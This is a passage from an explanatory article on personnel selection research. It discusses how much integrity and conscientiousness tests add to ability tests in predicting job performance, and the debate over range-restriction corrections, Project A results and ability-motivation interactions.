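Ability alone has a validity of 0.51, so the integrity test adds 0.14, an improvement of 27%. The calculation for conscientiousness, with a validity of 0.31, is:

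R = √(0.51² + 0.31²) = √(0.260 + 0.096) = √0.356 = 0.60

The gain is 0.09, or 18%. Integrity tests added more to ability than any other method in the 1998 paper, although work samples and structured interviews (in which every applicant answers the same planned questions) were more valid on their own. The last column of the table below shows what each method would have added if it had been unrelated to ability.

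| Method | Validity | Correlation with ability | R with ability | Gain | Gain if unrelated to ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness test | 0.31 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

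Work samples have the highest validity in the table, but their overlap with ability cuts what they add to an ability test roughly in half. If integrity scores had correlated 0.38 with ability, as work samples do, they would have added only 0.05. The effect is clearest for biographical questionnaires, which ask about things like school offices and hobbies. They are slightly more valid than conscientiousness tests but add almost nothing, and Schmidt and Hunter conclude that they partly measure mental ability.

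The case for integrity tests depends about as much on their low correlation with ability as on their validity. A publisher could raise an integrity test's validity by adding reasoning questions, but an employer who already tests reasoning would gain little from them.

Schmidt and Hunter also show how to estimate the gain's value in money. The extra output per hire each year equals the gain in validity, times the standard deviation of output in money, times the number of standard deviations by which the average hire outscores the average applicant. They put the standard deviation of output at 40% of salary or more, which is at least $16,000 for a job that pays $40,000. If the employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants, the average hire scores about 0.8 standard deviations above the average applicant. An increase of 0.14 in validity is then worth about 0.14 × $16,000 × 0.8, or $1,800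 per hire per year, before the cost of the test.

Ones and colleagues also argued that adding an integrity test would let more Black applicants pass. Black applicants scored about one standard deviation lower than white applicants on ability tests, on average, but the two groups scored about the same on integrity tests. If an employer set the pass mark so that half of white applicants passed, they estimated that about 16% of Black applicants would pass using the ability test alone, and about 25% would pass if the employer weighted the two tests equally. With the 1998 validities, equal weighting would barely reduce predictive accuracy, since the combined validity is still 0.65.

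Schmidt and Hunter cite research on how people learn their jobs to explain why conscientiousness helps. Among employees of equal mental ability, the more conscientious ones acquire more job knowledge, probably because they work harder and spend more time on their tasks. This added knowledge improves their performance.

### Combining results from separate studies

Schmidt and Hunter calculated the 0.65 from three correlations rather than measuring it in a group of applicants who had taken both tests. The validity of ability came from John Hunter's analysis for the US Department of Labor, which covered more than 32,000 workers in 515 jobs. The validity of integrity came from the 23 applicant studies, and the correlation between ability and integrity came from Ones's dissertation.

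Most validity studies had only 40 to 70 employees, far too few to measure a gain of 0.14 with any precision. Pooling studies gives a much steadier estimate of each correlation. But putting the pooled correlations into one formula assumes that they all describe the same applicants, applying for the same jobs, with performance measured in the same way.

The gain is fairly sensitive to two of the numbers that Schmidt and Hunter had to choose for integrity tests, their correlation with ability and their validity. If integrity correlated 0.20 with ability instead of zero, the gain would be 0.09 instead of 0.14. If the correlation stayed at zero but the validity were 0.34, the average from all 222 job-performance coefficients, the gain would be 0.10. Both gains would still be useful to an employer, but they would be smaller than the work sample's 0.12.

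The gain from adding integrity also depends on the job. The 0.51 for ability applies to jobs of medium complexity, which made up 62% of American jobs. In the same Department of Labor data, ability had a validity of 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones. If integrity had a validity of 0.41 in all of these jobs, it would raise validity by 0.13 over ability alone in the professional and managerial jobs and by 0.24 in the unskilled ones, where it would predict performance better than ability does. Ones and colleagues found no sign that integrity tests work less well in complex jobs, but they had only 11 coefficients for job performance in such jobs.

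The corrections also affect how the figures compare. Schmidt and Hunter corrected the validities of ability and integrity for range restriction but lacked the data to do this for work samples. The true validity of work samples could therefore be higher than 0.54, and integrity tests' lead over them, 0.14 to 0.12, is too small to mean much. An employer who checked the scores against real supervisors' ratings would see a correlation of about 0.47 rather than 0.65, because the ratings have a reliability of only 0.52. The correlation would be lower still if the employer could check only the people it had hired.

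Schmidt and Hunter simply assumed some of the other correlations with ability in their 1998 paper. They had no data on how reference checks relate to ability, so they used zero and noted that any larger correlation would lower the gain. The zero for integrity had more support, but the calculation was still valid only if it held among the applicants in the 23 studies.

### The 2016 update

Schmidt, In-Sue Oh and Jonathan Shaffer updated the 1998 paper in 2016, covering 100 years of research and 31 selection methods. A newer correction for range restriction raised the estimated validity of ability tests to 0.65. They estimated validity at 0.46 for integrity tests and 0.78 for the two combined, a gain of 0.13 over ability alone. Ability plus integrity was still the best pair, just ahead of ability plus a structured interview at 0.76.

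The estimated validity of conscientiousness tests fell from 0.31 to 0.22, and the validity they add to an ability test fell from 0.09 to 0.05. On these figures, an integrity test adds more than twice as much to an ability test as a conscientiousness test does. Other researchers have since disputed the corrections used in both papers and lowered many of the estimates.

### Whether integrity adds to conscientiousness

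Publishers of personality-based integrity tests have said that their tests measure responsibility, work ethic, proneness to violence, moral reasoning and energy level, among other things. Ones and colleagues suspected that the tests all measured much the same trait, conscientiousness in a broad sense. If so, the publishers' labels are an example of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that different names refer to different things. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter reported that integrity tests measure mostly conscientiousness, with some agreeableness and emotional stability.

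Schmidt and Hunter's figures imply that an employer who already tests for ability and conscientiousness would gain at least 0.05 in validity by adding an integrity test. They considered only pairs of methods, because they lacked the correlations needed to add a third. Ability and conscientiousness together have a validity of 0.60, while ability and integrity have 0.65. Adding conscientiousness to the second pair can't lower its validity, so all three scores together must have a validity of at least 0.65.

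Conscientiousness might add no validity over integrity. By the part correlation formula, this would happen if the two scores correlated 0.76, the ratio of their validities (0.31 / 0.41). If they correlated 0.50, adding conscientiousness to integrity would raise validity from 0.41 to 0.43.

Integrity tests could also have higher validity than conscientiousness scales (0.41 versus 0.31) just because they measure conscientiousness more reliably. Ones and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.81 for integrity tests. If both kinds of test measured exactly the same trait, the reliability of conscientiousness scales would have to be as low as about 0.46 to explain the difference in validity. This is implausibly low, given that the scales of the two personality questionnaires in Westfall and Yarkoni's study had an average reliability of 0.74.

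But that comparison may overstate the advantage of integrity tests. The 0.41 comes from the applicant studies, and Schmidt and Hunter don't say that the 0.31 does. If we use 0.34, the average for all the integrity studies, a reliability of 0.67 for conscientiousness scales would be enough to explain the gap, and many short scales are no more reliable than that. So we can't tell from these figures whether integrity tests measure anything that a good conscientiousness scale would miss.

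A better test is to give both kinds of questionnaire to the same people. *Construct‐based approach to developing a short, personality‐based measure of integrity* did this with a ten-item integrity scale in two samples of Canadian military recruits (388 and 429 people) and then in 200 civilians. The items fell into three groups, matching conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. In hierarchical regressions, the scale predicted both job performance and counterproductive behaviour beyond all of the Big Five.

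This increment is a little surprising. If integrity were only a blend of those three traits, the integrity scale would add nothing to a regression that already included them. The scale may measure something outside the Big Five, and its correlation with the HEXACO's honesty-humility scale supports this. Alternatively, measurement error in the Big Five scales could have created a false increment, like those Westfall and Yarkoni found between the NEO and the HEXACO.

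Psychologists still disagree about whether integrity is conscientiousness under another name, a sixth trait, or something else. *Integrity Tests* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 2016) reviews four accounts of how it relates to the Big Five. The question matters to an employer who already uses a full personality questionnaire, because a longer conscientiousness scale might do as well as buying an integrity test. An employer who has only an ability test can ignore it, since the gain over ability is the same either way.

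## How later research revised the estimates

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 figures were observed correlations that they or others had corrected upwards. For ability tests, the largest correction was for range restriction. Since 2022, personnel psychologists have argued over whether that correction was far too large. Critics have published much lower validities for ability tests, and lower ones for integrity and conscientiousness.

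### Range restriction

Suppose 200 people take a firm's ability test and the firm hires the 100 with the highest scores. The scores would have correlated 0.50 with performance if the firm had hired everyone, but the correlation is only 0.33 among the 100 it hired. The low scorers are missing, so the standard deviation of the hires' scores is about 60% of the applicants'. Health, motivation and luck vary about as much among the hires as they would among all the applicants, so ability accounts for less of the differences in the hires' performance.

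A psychologist who knows both standard deviations can reverse this. Dividing the applicants' standard deviation by the hires' gives a ratio called U, which here is 1 / 0.60 = 1.67. The correction is:

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r = 0.33, this gives 0.50 again. Employers who want to know how well the test would sort new applicants need the corrected figure.

The firm might instead hire the half of applicants who interview best and give them the ability test afterwards. Interview ratings correlate 0.50 with test scores. Psychologists call this indirect range restriction, and it is usually much milder than direct restriction. The standard deviation of the staff's test scores is about 92% of the applicants'. If the interview predicts performance only because it picks up ability, the test's correlation with performance falls from 0.50 to 0.47. A psychologist who corrected that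 0.47 with a U of 1.67 would get 0.66, much higher than the correct value of 0.50.

### The case that earlier studies overcorrected

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that their field had made this mistake for decades, and acknowledged making it themselves and teaching it to students. Calculating U requires applicants' scores, so meta-analysts took it from studies of applicants, where the employer had often used the test to hire. They then applied the average U to every study they had collected. But about 80% of validity studies test current employees, whom the employer has usually chosen in some other way.

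Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.50 between two different selection methods. At that correlation, the standard deviation of employees' scores is at least 90% of the applicants' unless the employer hired one applicant in ten or fewer.

The 0.51 for ability tests was their main example. The average observed correlation in John Hunter's data was 0.28. Correcting for error in the supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Yet none of the employers in those studies had used the test scores to hire. Hunter had no applicant data, so he pooled employees from all the jobs and treated the spread of their scores as the spread among applicants for each job. By this method, the standard deviation of scores among employees in a typical job was 67% of that among applicants. To get a figure that low, employers would have had to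 hire on something that correlated about 0.90 with the test, and turn away most applicants. In a later set of 264 similar studies, the figure was 94%.

Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the range correction. They also included jobs at every level of complexity, whereas Schmidt and Hunter had used only those of medium complexity, and averaged in newer American studies and two European meta-analyses. These changes lowered the estimate by 0.20, to 0.31. Dropping the range correction accounts for about 0.15 of that fall.

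Their figure for integrity tests is also 0.31, but it is the average of two estimates. The first is the 1998 paper's 0.41, raised to 0.44 by a method designed for indirect range restriction. They had no objection to correcting it because it came from studies of applicants. The second is 0.18, from a 2012 meta-analysis. For conscientiousness, they combined several meta-analyses without a range correction and got 0.19, compared with 0.31 in 1998. The 2023 follow-up article by Sackett and colleagues gives 0.21.

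Validity also varies widely across settings, which Schmidt and Hunter's table of averages did not show. In the 2023 figures, the validity of integrity tests had a standard deviation of 0.20 across settings, and it would be below 0.05 in about one setting in ten.

### What the revised figures imply for the gain

The table below uses the revised validities in the formula that Schmidt and Hunter used, which assumes that ability and disposition are uncorrelated. The 2022 gains are therefore recalculations rather than published results.

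| Test added to ability | Validity of ability | Validity of added test | R together | Gain in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity, 1998 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Integrity, 2022 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness, 1998 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Conscientiousness, 2022 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The gain in R from adding an integrity test hardly changed, even though the test's estimated validity fell by a quarter. The test added 0.17 to R² in the 1998 estimates and adds only 0.10 in the current ones. However, R now starts lower, so the same addition to R² raises it by more. For a $40,000 job, Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of the gain's money value falls only from about $1,800 to about $1,600 per hire per year.

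The assumption that integrity and ability scores are uncorrelated affects the estimated gain more than the revision does. Sackett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which ability and personality scores correlated about 0.10 on average. If integrity scores correlated 0.10 with ability, the gain would be 0.11.

The revision made a bigger difference to how much ability tests add to other selection methods. In the 2023 article, Sackett and colleagues combined tests of ability, integrity and conscientiousness with biographical questionnaires, structured interviews and situational judgment tests, which ask applicants how they would handle problems at work. Leaving out the ability test lowered the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the revised ones. The regression weight on integrity rose from 0.16 to 0.28, while the weight on conscientiousness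 fell from 0.09 to −0.04. On these figures, an employer who already used the other five methods would gain almost nothing from a conscientiousness test.

Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024) examined combinations of the same six methods in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*. They concluded that leaving out ability tests generally causes little or no loss of validity and substantially reduces the disadvantage to Black applicants. If they are right, an employer could reasonably start with an integrity test and an interview and ask whether an ability test adds enough to them, instead of starting with the ability test.

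### How narrow employees' scores are

The critics disagree with Sackett and colleagues mainly about how much narrower the range of scores is among employees than among applicants. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argue that whatever employers used to choose among applicants could plausibly correlate as high as 0.90 with the test under study. They also cite several studies in which it was not unusual for employers to hire 30% of applicants or fewer.

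They also argue that Case IV, the correction method Sackett and colleagues used, understates how much selection lowers validity. Case IV assumes that the original hiring decision was related to performance only through the trait that the test measures, as was true of the interview in the earlier example. But suppose the interview also picks up other useful qualities and predicts performance as well as the ability test does, with a correlation of 0.50. Hiring the better half by interview would then lower the ability test's correlation with performance from 0.50 to 0.41. The standard deviation of test scores among those hired would still be 92% of that among all applicants, so a small loss of spread can go with a larger loss of validity.

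In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) argues that employers select for ability even when they don't test it. They ask for qualifications and hold interviews, both of which are related to ability, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. He also objects to comparing 0.51 with 0.31, because the two figures cover different ranges of jobs.

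Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, say that the amount of range restriction depends on the test. They put the standard deviation of employees' scores at about 70% of applicants' for ability tests and about 90% for personality tests. This would matter for incremental validity, because correcting for range restriction on both kinds of test would raise the validity of ability much more than that of conscientiousness. They recommend estimating the spread among applicants from national data on job applicants and adjusting it downwards, since people who apply for the same job are more alike than job applicants in general.

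The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence in a 1984 meta-analysis. Oh and colleagues quote the part reporting that validities are roughly equal in studies of current employees and studies that follow people over time. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) quote the rest, which reports that validities in both are higher than in studies where the employer used the test to hire. The average validities were 0.34 for current employees, 0.30 for people tested before the outcome but not hired on the test, and 0.26 for people hired on it. Sackett and colleagues would expect this order, although the differences are modest.

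In 2019, Jesús Salgado and Silvia Moscoso went back to hundreds of the original reports behind Hunter's data and found that the standard deviation among employees was 77% of the pooled figure, not 67%. Applicants for one job vary less than workers across all jobs, and when Sackett and colleagues adjusted for this, the percentage rose to 86%. The same adjustment gave 94% for the newer set of studies, which covered about 38,000 people.

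The next table shows how much this matters. It starts from their validity estimate of 0.31 for ability, applies the correction formula given earlier, and adds an integrity test that has the same validity and no correlation with ability.

| Employees' SD as a share of applicants' | Basis | Validity of ability | R with integrity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | Hunter's estimate | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
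| 77% | 2019 reanalysis | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 86% | 2019 reanalysis, adjusted | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 94% | Newer studies, adjusted | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 100% | No correction | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

Ability is clearly the better predictor under Hunter's estimate, but the two tests predict equally well if no correction is made. Adding an integrity test raises validity by 0.10 to 0.13 across these estimates. The formula is for direct range restriction, so it could understate the correction for ability. If the validity of ability were 0.65, as Schmidt and his co-authors estimated in 2016, an integrity test with a validity of 0.31 would add 0.07. The dispute therefore matters less to an employer deciding whether to add an integrity test than to one deciding whether to keep an ability test.

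In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) favour a correction whenever the necessary information exists. Most of the studies in these meta-analyses lack it because the researchers never recorded how the employer had originally hired its staff. Sackett and colleagues would rather accept an estimate that is slightly too low than risk one that is much too high.

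*Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions*, another commentary on the 2023 article, rejects any practical use of corrected validities because real workplaces have both measurement error and range restriction. This is a fair point about what an employer will see when it checks its own hires. But the employer uses the test on applicants before rejecting any of them, and the correction is meant to estimate how well the test works on that full group.

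### Newer data on ability

Most of Hunter's data were more than 50 years old by the time of this debate. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from studies from this century, with 40,740 people in total. The average observed correlation was 0.16. It was 0.22 after corrections for error in the performance measures and, in the studies that followed people over time, for range restriction.

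Some psychologists suspected that these studies were biased against ability tests, because researchers who want to promote a new test often compare it with an ability test. Sackett, a coauthor of the meta-analysis, and his colleagues checked this in a preliminary analysis. They found that ability tests were about equally valid in studies where a new test added validity, studies that looked for such a gain and found none, and studies that did not look for one.

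Jobs have also changed. An early version of the meta-analysis suggested that manufacturing now matters less and teamwork more, so supervisors rate cooperation and helpfulness as well as the quantity and quality of work. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) attributes the decline to education. Steel and Fariborzi examined 649 validity coefficients for ability from four periods and found that the share of performance differences explained by ability, after correction, had fallen from as much as 42.3% to 2.6%. Applicants for the same occupation had become more alike in ability. Many employers now require a degree, which already screens for ability, so an ability test adds less information about the remaining applicants. They also found that corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about three quarters of cases.

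Validities for ability and integrity tests need to come from the same period, and preferably from the same applicants, to be combined. The newest figure for ability is 0.22, but the 0.31 for integrity relies heavily on studies from before 1993, and the validity of integrity tests may have fallen as well. Combining the two figures gives an R of 0.38 and a gain of 0.16, as if integrity tests had become more useful than they were in 1998. If their validity had fallen in the same proportion as that of ability tests, it would now be 0.22, and the gain would be only 0.09.

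### The dispute over integrity tests

Another problem with the integrity figure is that it averages two results that don't agree. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) analysed 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test. They estimated a validity of 0.15 for job performance (0.18 when corrected for range restriction) and 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour.

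They also compared studies by test publishers with studies by other researchers. The validity for job performance was 0.27 in the test publishers' studies and 0.12 in the rest. In 1992, Ones and colleagues had found almost no difference between published and unpublished studies, which reassured them. That comparison could not have revealed this gap, because a test publisher's study can appear in a journal and an independent one can remain unpublished.

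Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, rejected these estimates. They said that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had used only part of the available data, included scales that were not integrity tests, and made mistakes in correcting for range restriction and comparing groups of studies. They also argued that the gap between publishers and others might have causes other than bias.

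In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) replied that they had reviewed every study they could get from the earlier meta-analysis. Only about 30% met their standards. Some types of study they excluded had suspiciously high validities, including corrected values of up to 0.80 in studies involving polygraphs.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to find out why the results differed. They focused on studies that tested applicants, measured outcomes later and did not rely on self-reports. For job performance, each meta-analysis had about two dozen studies of applicants followed over time, with roughly 7,000 people in total. But the average uncorrected correlation was 0.25 in the older meta-analysis and 0.11 in the newer one.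 Sackett and Schmitt thought the choice of studies, the corrections and chance were all unlikely explanations. They could not investigate further because neither team had published a full list of its studies and results.

This leaves the increment very uncertain. If ability has a validity of 0.31 and is uncorrelated with integrity, adding an integrity test raises validity by 0.23 using the older meta-analysis's corrected validity of 0.44, but by 0.05 using the newer one's 0.18. The gain of 0.13 comes from using the midpoint of those two validities. An employer should give more weight to the lower figure if the tests it is considering have been studied mainly by their publishers.

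### Applicants and current employees

In 1992, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* warned that studies of current employees may overstate how well integrity tests predict counterproductive behaviour among applicants. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their honesty or diligence on a questionnaire because they want the job, while current employees have little.

For conscientiousness, there is less evidence from job applicants. In *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022) searched for studies from 1980 to 2020 that compared questionnaire scores with supervisors' ratings. About 12% of the results came from real applicants whose performance was measured later, and about 70% came from employees who were tested and rated at around the same time.

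Applicants' scores predicted their performance, with an average correlation of 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.22) across nine results from 2,497 applicants. For employees tested and rated at the same time, the average was 0.18. The difference is not statistically significant, but nine results are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Watrin and colleagues did not correct either correlation because too few studies reported the necessary information. Companies that sell the tests may also have withheld weak results.

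Watrin and colleagues doubt that the similar correlations rule out a problem with faking. They cite studies suggesting that 30% to 50% of applicants fake on personality tests. Even a little faking can affect who gets hired. If a firm has three vacancies and three of its 100 applicants exaggerate enough to come top, all three jobs go to people with false scores. When researchers ask people to answer honestly and then to fake, the two sets of scores can correlate below 0.50, although real applicants seem to distort their answers less.

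If abler applicants are better at faking, the validity coefficient of a conscientiousness score could stay the same while its increment over ability shrank. Watrin and colleagues cite evidence that conscientiousness scores and ability correlate more strongly when people fake. If the correlation among applicants were 0.20 instead of zero, the gain from conscientiousness in the 2022 figures would fall from 0.05 to 0.03. None of the applicant studies that Watrin and colleagues found measured both conscientiousness and ability, so none could test this directly.

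## Which outcomes dispositions help to predict

Most of the gains calculated so far are for overall job performance, which supervisors usually rate. But a measure's gain depends on the outcome it is used to predict. A questionnaire that adds nothing to predictions of how well mechanics repair trucks may add a lot to predictions of who turns up for work.

### Project A

The clearest evidence comes from Project A, a US Army programme that measured several outcomes in the same people. The Army started it in 1982 to improve how it chose recruits and assigned them to jobs. In 1985, researchers tested about 9,500 serving soldiers in 19 jobs (Campbell and Zook, 1991, *Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel*). McHenry and colleagues published an analysis of this phase in 1990. The main results cover nine of the jobs, including infantryman, mechanic and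 medic. In those nine jobs, 4,039 soldiers had complete data (Oppler, McCloy and colleagues, *Exploring the Limits in Personnel Selection and Classification*).

Ability scores came from the aptitude tests the Army already used to select recruits. The researchers added a temperament questionnaire with scores for adjustment, dependability, achievement and physical condition.

They then scored each soldier on five outcomes. Core technical proficiency is skill at the tasks specific to a job, such as loading a tank's main gun. General soldiering proficiency is skill at tasks that every soldier needs, such as reading a map. They measured both with hands-on and written tests. The score for effort and leadership combined ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers with a count of awards. The score for personal discipline combined ratings of self-control, integrity and obedience to regulations with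 disciplinary records and speed of promotion. The score for physical fitness and military bearing combined ratings with the result of a fitness test.

The figures below are multiple correlations (R), averaged over the nine jobs. Campbell and Zook corrected them for range restriction and for R's tendency to fall in a new sample.

| Outcome | Ability alone | Temperament alone | Ability and temperament | Gain over ability |
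|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core technical proficiency | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| General soldiering proficiency | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Effort and leadership | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Personal discipline | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Physical fitness and military bearing | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The Army would have had no reason to use the questionnaire to predict technical skill alone. Adding it to the ability tests more than doubled the validity for predicting discipline. The gains for effort and discipline are closer when measured in R², at 0.08 for effort and 0.10 for discipline.

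The temperament scores predicted technical proficiency with a validity of 0.25. If they had been unrelated to ability, adding them to the ability tests would have raised R from 0.63 to 0.68. R stayed at 0.63, so the ability tests already covered most of what the questionnaire measured about technical skill.

The four temperament scales also differed in what they predicted. Dependability correlated 0.30 with discipline and 0.21 with effort and leadership, while achievement correlated 0.20 with discipline and 0.33 with effort and leadership. The physical condition scale correlated 0.30 with fitness and bearing and had almost no relation to discipline. It probably measures self-reported fitness more than disposition, so the gain of 0.21 in the last row is weaker evidence about disposition than the other gains are.

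One objection is that the researchers measured technical skill with tests, which favours ability scores, and discipline largely with ratings. Campbell and Zook checked this by statistically removing from the two proficiency scores what the written tests had in common, and from the other three scores what the ratings had in common. The results for discipline changed little, with a validity of 0.28 for temperament and 0.19 for ability. But for effort and leadership, the validity of ability rose from 0.31 to 0.46, while the validity of temperament fell from 0.33 to 0.31. Temperament's advantage in predicting effort therefore depends on how one measures effort.

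The soldiers had also already enlisted, so they had less reason than applicants to give flattering answers. Campbell and Zook said that the results needed to be checked on people who were tested before their performance was measured, and the Army later tested more than 49,000 new recruits to do this.

### Theft, absence and helpfulness

Besides counterproductive behaviour such as theft, psychologists study its rough opposite, citizenship behaviour, which includes volunteering time and helping colleagues. Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance*, estimated that, after corrections, general mental ability correlates −0.02 with counterproductive behaviour, across 35 samples, and 0.23 with citizenship behaviour, across 43.

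They also compared ability with the Big Five personality traits. Personality was much more important than ability for counterproductive behaviour, about equally important for citizenship behaviour, and much less important for performance of the job's main tasks.

When ability barely predicts an outcome, nearly all of a disposition test's validity is incremental. The 2012 meta-analysis of integrity tests by Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues gave a validity of 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour. If integrity is uncorrelated with ability, adding an integrity test to an ability test raises R from 0.02 to 0.32. For job performance, the gain based on the same meta-analysis is only 0.05. The dispute over how well integrity tests predict job performance therefore matters much less to a shop that mainly wants to reduce theft.

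The near-zero correlation with ability may depend on who reports the misconduct. Fradera (2014), in *There's a problem with assuming the most intelligent candidates make the best*, notes that when Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues left out studies in which employees reported on themselves, abler employees seemed to misbehave less. Fradera's explanation is that abler employees misbehave as much as anyone but supervisors notice less of it. Supervisors might also give good workers the benefit of the doubt, or abler employees might behave better and be more candid about their lapses. In each case, a disposition test would have a little less to add to predictions based on ability when supervisors report the misconduct.

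Criminology also gives a reason to expect a real effect of ability, since people who foresee the consequences of their actions tend to offend less. *Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior* calls the evidence for this effect in the workplace "mixed at best", because early studies found it and the 2014 meta-analysis did not. Fradera suggests that people of low ability with a history of truancy or crime may rarely get into the workplaces that psychologists study. Such range restriction would hide some of the effect of ability.

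### School and college grades

Ability and conscientiousness both predict grades. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* uses data from Project TALENT, which gave 59 ability tests and a set of personality scales to more than 300,000 American high school students in 1960. The analysis covers 35,932 of them who later earned a degree and reported their college grades in a follow-up survey.

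After corrections for range restriction and for error in the grades, ability had a validity of 0.41 and conscientiousness 0.22. The two scores correlated at 0.22 among all the students tested. With these figures, the formula for two predictors gives a multiple correlation of 0.43, so conscientiousness adds about 0.02. It would have added more than 0.05 if it had been unrelated to ability.

The increment shrinks further if a college also looks at high school grades. Conscientious students had better high school grades, and these predicted college grades better than either test score did. With ability and high school grades already in the regression, conscientiousness had a weight of only 0.06 and added less than 0.01 to R. The small increment is partly due to over-control, because high school grades mediated about half of the estimated effect of conscientiousness.

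The data are old, and students reported their own grades. Leaving out people who never finished college also narrowed the range of ability, but not of conscientiousness. The standard deviation of ability among graduates was 77% of that among all the students. For ability and personality tests in the workplace, Oh and colleagues claimed a similar but much smaller difference.

More recent research summarised in the college study also finds that both traits predict academic performance. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mammadov found that conscientiousness improved predictions of academic performance beyond ability alone at several levels of education. In 2023, Friedrich and Schütz found that each trait independently predicted the grades of 3,775 German students in their final year of school.

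### Adding or multiplying

All the calculations so far add ability and disposition together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. An old theory says that performance is ability multiplied by motivation, so an employee who lacked either one entirely would achieve nothing. If the theory is right, an additive formula could misjudge the value of a disposition score.

To test this, researchers put both scores on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiply them together for each person, and add the product to the regression as a third predictor:

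predicted performance = b₁ × ability + b₂ × motivation + b₃ × (ability × motivation)

The effect of ability on performance is then b₁ + b₃ × motivation. For example, if b₁ = 0.24 and b₃ = 0.10, the effect is 0.14 for someone one standard deviation below average in motivation and 0.34 for someone one standard deviation above. If b₃ is zero, ability matters equally at every level of motivation. Statisticians call the product of ability and motivation an interaction term.

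In *Ability-personality interactions when predicting job performance* (1998), Paul Sackett and two colleagues looked for interactions between ability and personality in four data sets, including Project A's, and reported no more than chance would produce.

Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, tested the theory with measures of motivation such as work drive, effort and goals. None of the studies they found reported the correlations they needed, so they asked the researchers for data. In 40 samples with 8,507 people, adding the interaction between ability and motivation raised the corrected R from 0.56 to 0.58. Before corrections, the effect of ability was 0.22 at low motivation, 0.24 at average and 0.25 at high.

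The gain in R was larger for job performance alone, from 0.48 to 0.52, or from 0.30 to 0.32 before corrections. But those samples averaged only 156 people, and in samples that small, adding a random variable would raise an R of 0.30 by about 0.01. The direction of the interaction between ability and motivation was also inconsistent. The effect of ability was clearly larger at high motivation in 23 of 67 separate analyses, clearly smaller in 17, and about the same in 27.

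The college data allow a more precise estimate because the sample is large. The interaction between ability and conscientiousness was statistically significant, but it added less than 0.01 to R.

These results show that addition predicts about as well as multiplication, but they don't rule out a multiplicative process. If performance were exactly ability times motivation, and each had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, someone who scored 12 on both would have a performance of 144, and the best additive formula would predict 140. If the two traits were also unrelated, their interaction would account for only about 2% of the variation in performance. The two models differ most for people with almost no ability or motivation, and few such people have jobs. An employer can therefore safely add the two scores for the applicants it usually sees.

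Some evidence supports a different kind of interaction, in which conscientiousness compensates for low ability. This is the opposite of the multiplicative theory, in which motivation helps able people most. Harris-Watson, Kung and colleagues argue in *The Interaction between Conscientiousness and General Mental Ability* that people who find a job hard to understand can still work at learning it and follow the rules carefully. In three of their four samples of employees, conscientiousness helped people of low to moderate ability do their main tasks, but high levels of it did little for very able people or even hurt their performance. In two studies in *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on the Link Between Personality*, Harris found a similar pattern for counterproductive behaviour, which was most strongly linked to personality among people of low ability.

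If this holds up, the average increment of a conscientiousness test would be too low an estimate for some employers and too high for others, depending on how able their applicants are. But Harris-Watson and colleagues also allowed the effect of conscientiousness to curve, which makes a regression more likely to fit chance patterns, and two of their samples had 300 people or fewer.

### What an overall rating can hide

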